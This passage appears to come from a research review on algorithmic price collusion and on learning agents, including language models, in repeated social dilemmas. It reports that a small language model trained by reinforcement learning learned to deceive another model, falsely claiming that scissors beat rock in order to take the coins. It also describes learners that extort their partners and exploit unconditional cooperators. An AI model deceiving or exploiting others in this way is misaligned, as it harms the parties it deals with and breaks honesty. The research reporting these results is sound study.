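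Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in an equilibrium and that the average firm gave up only 0.2% of its potential payoff. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the losses in that study as one-step losses, which could explain much of the difference, because a single departure can be unprofitable even when a longer one is profitable. Suppose T = 5.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and a partner retaliates for exactly one round and then cooperates again. A player who defects once and cooperates during the retaliation earns 5.5 + 0 = 5.5 over two rounds, less than the 6 it would get from cooperating in both. A player who defects in both rounds earns 5.5 + 1 = 6.5.

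The training also differed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's main pairs played for a fixed 2 million rounds and restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds. Only five other pairs followed the original procedure, so the amount a typical pair from the 2020 study could have gained is less certain.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched firms from different pairs without further training. Their collusion index, which compares prices with the competitive and monopoly levels, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. This drop could have occurred even if the firms had learned to punish, because two firms that had learned to defend different prices would each treat the other's normal price as a deviation. But when the trained firms faced a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, they undercut it and accepted permanent punishment. They had apparently learned to cooperate with one particular partner,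 and this cooperation lasted because neither firm tried the sequence of prices that would have exploited the other.

Part of the wider dispute comes from differences in how algorithms explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had studied learners whose high prices disappeared when they also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that those learners explored mechanically, and that learners which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. A learner explores mechanically if its starting Q-values are so high that each price it tries earns less than estimated, which makes it move on to the next. Calvano and colleagues had found almost perfect collusion in 2020 when they relied on high starting values alone for exploration. But how a pair reaches high prices is a separate question from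 what keeps them high. The pair in Bertrand and colleagues' theorem, for example, needs optimistic starting values to reach Pavlov, but Pavlov is still a true equilibrium.

Buyers pay the same price whichever kind of collusion it is. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Abada and colleagues' view that the harm comes from the prices, not from the policies that produce them. Calvano and colleagues counter that firms would soon abandon software that plainly failed to maximise their profit. A profitable deviation worth 17.5% would give a firm good reason to switch, but the firm would first have to find that deviation. Finding it by experiment could be costly, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate it only because they had the rival's complete strategy.

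### Training time and identical algorithms

At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tested, a pair of learners needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. If firms changed their prices every five minutes, that would take eight years. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits began to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. But the simulated rival would probably differ from the real one. When Calvano and colleagues matched learners from different pairs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The learners then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but even tens of thousands of rounds at five minutes each would take months.

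Other algorithms may learn to collude faster than Q-learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that learners with neural networks reached collusive strategies sooner, but only in some runs.

Another objection is that the simulated firms usually run identical software. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that coordination may be easier between programs of the same kind, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes a line of research in which high prices are a by-product of this symmetry. Making the firms themselves different had only a limited effect on the profit gain, which was still 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's and fell below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random.

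Firms can differ in their learning rules as well as their costs. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studied bandit learners, which estimate the payoff of each action without keeping track of a changing state. Whether they colluded depended heavily on the algorithm, and under some conditions nobody could predict the outcome. An average over pairs of Q-learners is therefore a poor guide to a market in which each firm buys or builds its own software.

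### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, because firms rarely disclose their pricing technology (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*). They therefore looked for abrupt, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

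Comparing adopters with other stations could still be misleading, because a station might adopt software in response to local market changes that also affect its margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A brand's national decision makes each of its stations more likely to adopt but is unlikely to depend on any one station's local market.

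Adoption increased margins only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose if both adopted the software, but not if only one did. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

The result for a single adopter helps to distinguish collusion from another explanation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology. That effect doesn't require two learning algorithms, so we would expect it to raise prices somewhat when only one of two stations adopts a pricing algorithm.

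The German pattern is what we would expect if two programs had learned to avoid competing, but the study can't show that they did. The stations' software may not have used reinforcement learning. Both stations might also have bought it from the same supplier. In a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss the possibility that a supplier coordinates the firms that use its product, and they conclude only that the software may have softened competition. Margins also don't show whether a station would have punished a rival for cutting its price, so they can't settle the dispute over whether the collusion is genuine or spurious.

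### Language models trained on their own payoffs

A Q-learner starts with arbitrary estimates of each action's value. A language model, by contrast, has already learned habits from human text, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful, so it may cooperate in its first game, before it has received any payoff.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether these habits persist after training. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The model plays a batch of games, and GRPO compares the return in each game with the average of the others, then makes the choices that did better more likely. The same model played both sides, but each choice got credit only for the reward of the player who made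 it, so the training didn't amount to maximising the pair's total reward.

Piche and colleagues used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the learners gave future rewards enough weight for cooperation to be the best reply to tit-for-tat. A fixed number of rounds might encourage defection, but the researchers found no difference when the length was random. Every model's average payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and fell towards that level as training continued.

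The same thing happened in two games about dividing goods. In Split No-Comm, two players claim shares of hats, books and balls, and each player values each type of item at either 1 or 10. Both players know these values, and their combined reward is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before making their claims.

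If both players always claim every coin, each gets five, worth 50 or 5 with equal probability, for an average of 27.5. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each averages 50. Ordinary training led the models to tell the truth about their hands but still claim all the coins. When Piche and colleagues rewarded each player for the total payoff, the models averaged 49.9, which shows that they could find the cooperative solution and that they claimed every coin under ordinary training because of the rewards.

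### Cooperation that resists exploitation

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. It gives extra credit to actions that help a player's partner when the player has recently done better than average, and to actions that hurt the partner when the player has done worse. Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished model plays without seeing its partner's.

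Over three training runs, models trained in this way averaged 2.96 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 3. Models trained without the alignment term averaged exactly 1. Against a constant defector, the aligned model cooperated in the first round and then mostly defected, much like tit-for-tat. In a ten-round game against a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns 0.9 a round and the defector earns 1.4.

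The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's payoff first where the two differ.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two aligned models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Aligned model against defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator against defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

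Reciprocity kept the aligned models from losing much to defectors, but they also exploited players who cooperated unconditionally. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 to the cooperator's 103. Nothing in the results suggests that they gave any weight to the payoff of a partner who didn't retaliate.

Piche and colleagues also trained new models to do well against a fixed opponent. When the opponent was an aligned model, the new model learned to cooperate. When it was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with no training in the game, a much smaller Qwen model learned to cheat within about 50 training steps. For example, the Qwen model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced similar exploitation. Both OpenAI models used low reasoning effort, so a stronger model, or the same model with more time to reason,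 might not make this mistake.

Alignment training failed in one of eight runs in the prisoner's dilemma, and in each of the other two games, two of eight runs ended at about the payoff for constant defection. The failed runs eventually stopped following the required answer format, so they may reflect unstable training more than the incentives of the game. The successful models all came from one family, Qwen 2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, from another family, all three runs failed.

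### What prompting and human text contribute

A prompted model can cooperate without learning anything from its payoffs. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to copy its partner's last move, and it behaved much like a tit-for-tat player in the prisoner's dilemma. Similar instructions didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model also had to decide what counted as cooperating. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show whether self-interested learning leads to reciprocity. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B's generosity towards the Qwen model is evidence about its earlier training, not about what it would learn from repeated play.

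Even when a language model learns from its payoffs, its earlier training affects where it starts. Its training data probably contains text about the prisoner's dilemma, including advice to play tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and called the two actions A and B, but a model might still recognise the payoffs. If it learned to reciprocate, we couldn't easily tell whether it had discovered the strategy through play or had only become more likely to use one from its earlier training.

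This problem affects the two main results differently. Ordinary training led to defection even though the models' cooperative habits should have made it less likely, which makes that result more striking. For the aligned models, those habits may have helped. They weren't enough on their own, since the runs without the alignment term started from the same model and still ended in defection, but the method might have worked less well without them. Advantage Alignment had also solved social dilemmas with small networks that had not been trained on text, so the method doesn't require human text, even if human text made these particular strategies easier to find.

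### Learning to recognise the partner

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) avoided the influence of human text by using small recurrent networks. Their prisoner's dilemma had T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1 and lasted 100 rounds. Each network saw the whole history of the current game, so it could adapt during the game to the kind of partner it had. Training updated the network's weights between games.

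A learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a memory-one player with random, fixed probabilities of cooperating, without being told which kind of partner it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other, even when they trained as independent learners with A2C, a standard actor–critic method. So independent learners that see their partner's actions can learn to cooperate without a built-in model of how the partner learns.

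The learners ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the random players, and also when they kept the random players but told each learner whom it was facing. A learner that knows its partner from the start doesn't need to adapt during the game, so it can learn to defect against other learners while treating the random players differently.

Weis and colleagues explain the result through extortion, which means getting a partner to cooperate more while keeping the larger share of the benefit. They first trained a network to adapt to random players and then froze it. With A2C, a new network trained against it earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With Weis and colleagues' own learning method, the new network earned only about 0.9, but that was still more than its partner earned. When two extorting networks then trained against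 each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With A2C, though, some pairs later went back to defecting.

Piche and colleagues also varied their models' partners by including earlier versions of the same model. Removing those versions cut the average payoff in Split No-Comm from 111 to 83, but the models still defected when the versions were included without the alignment term. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar to have the effect of randomly chosen strategies, or the effect may not carry over to language models. Weis and colleagues expect it to carry over, since language models already adapt to what they have seen in a conversation, but their experiments used networks with only 128 hidden units and a game with two actions.
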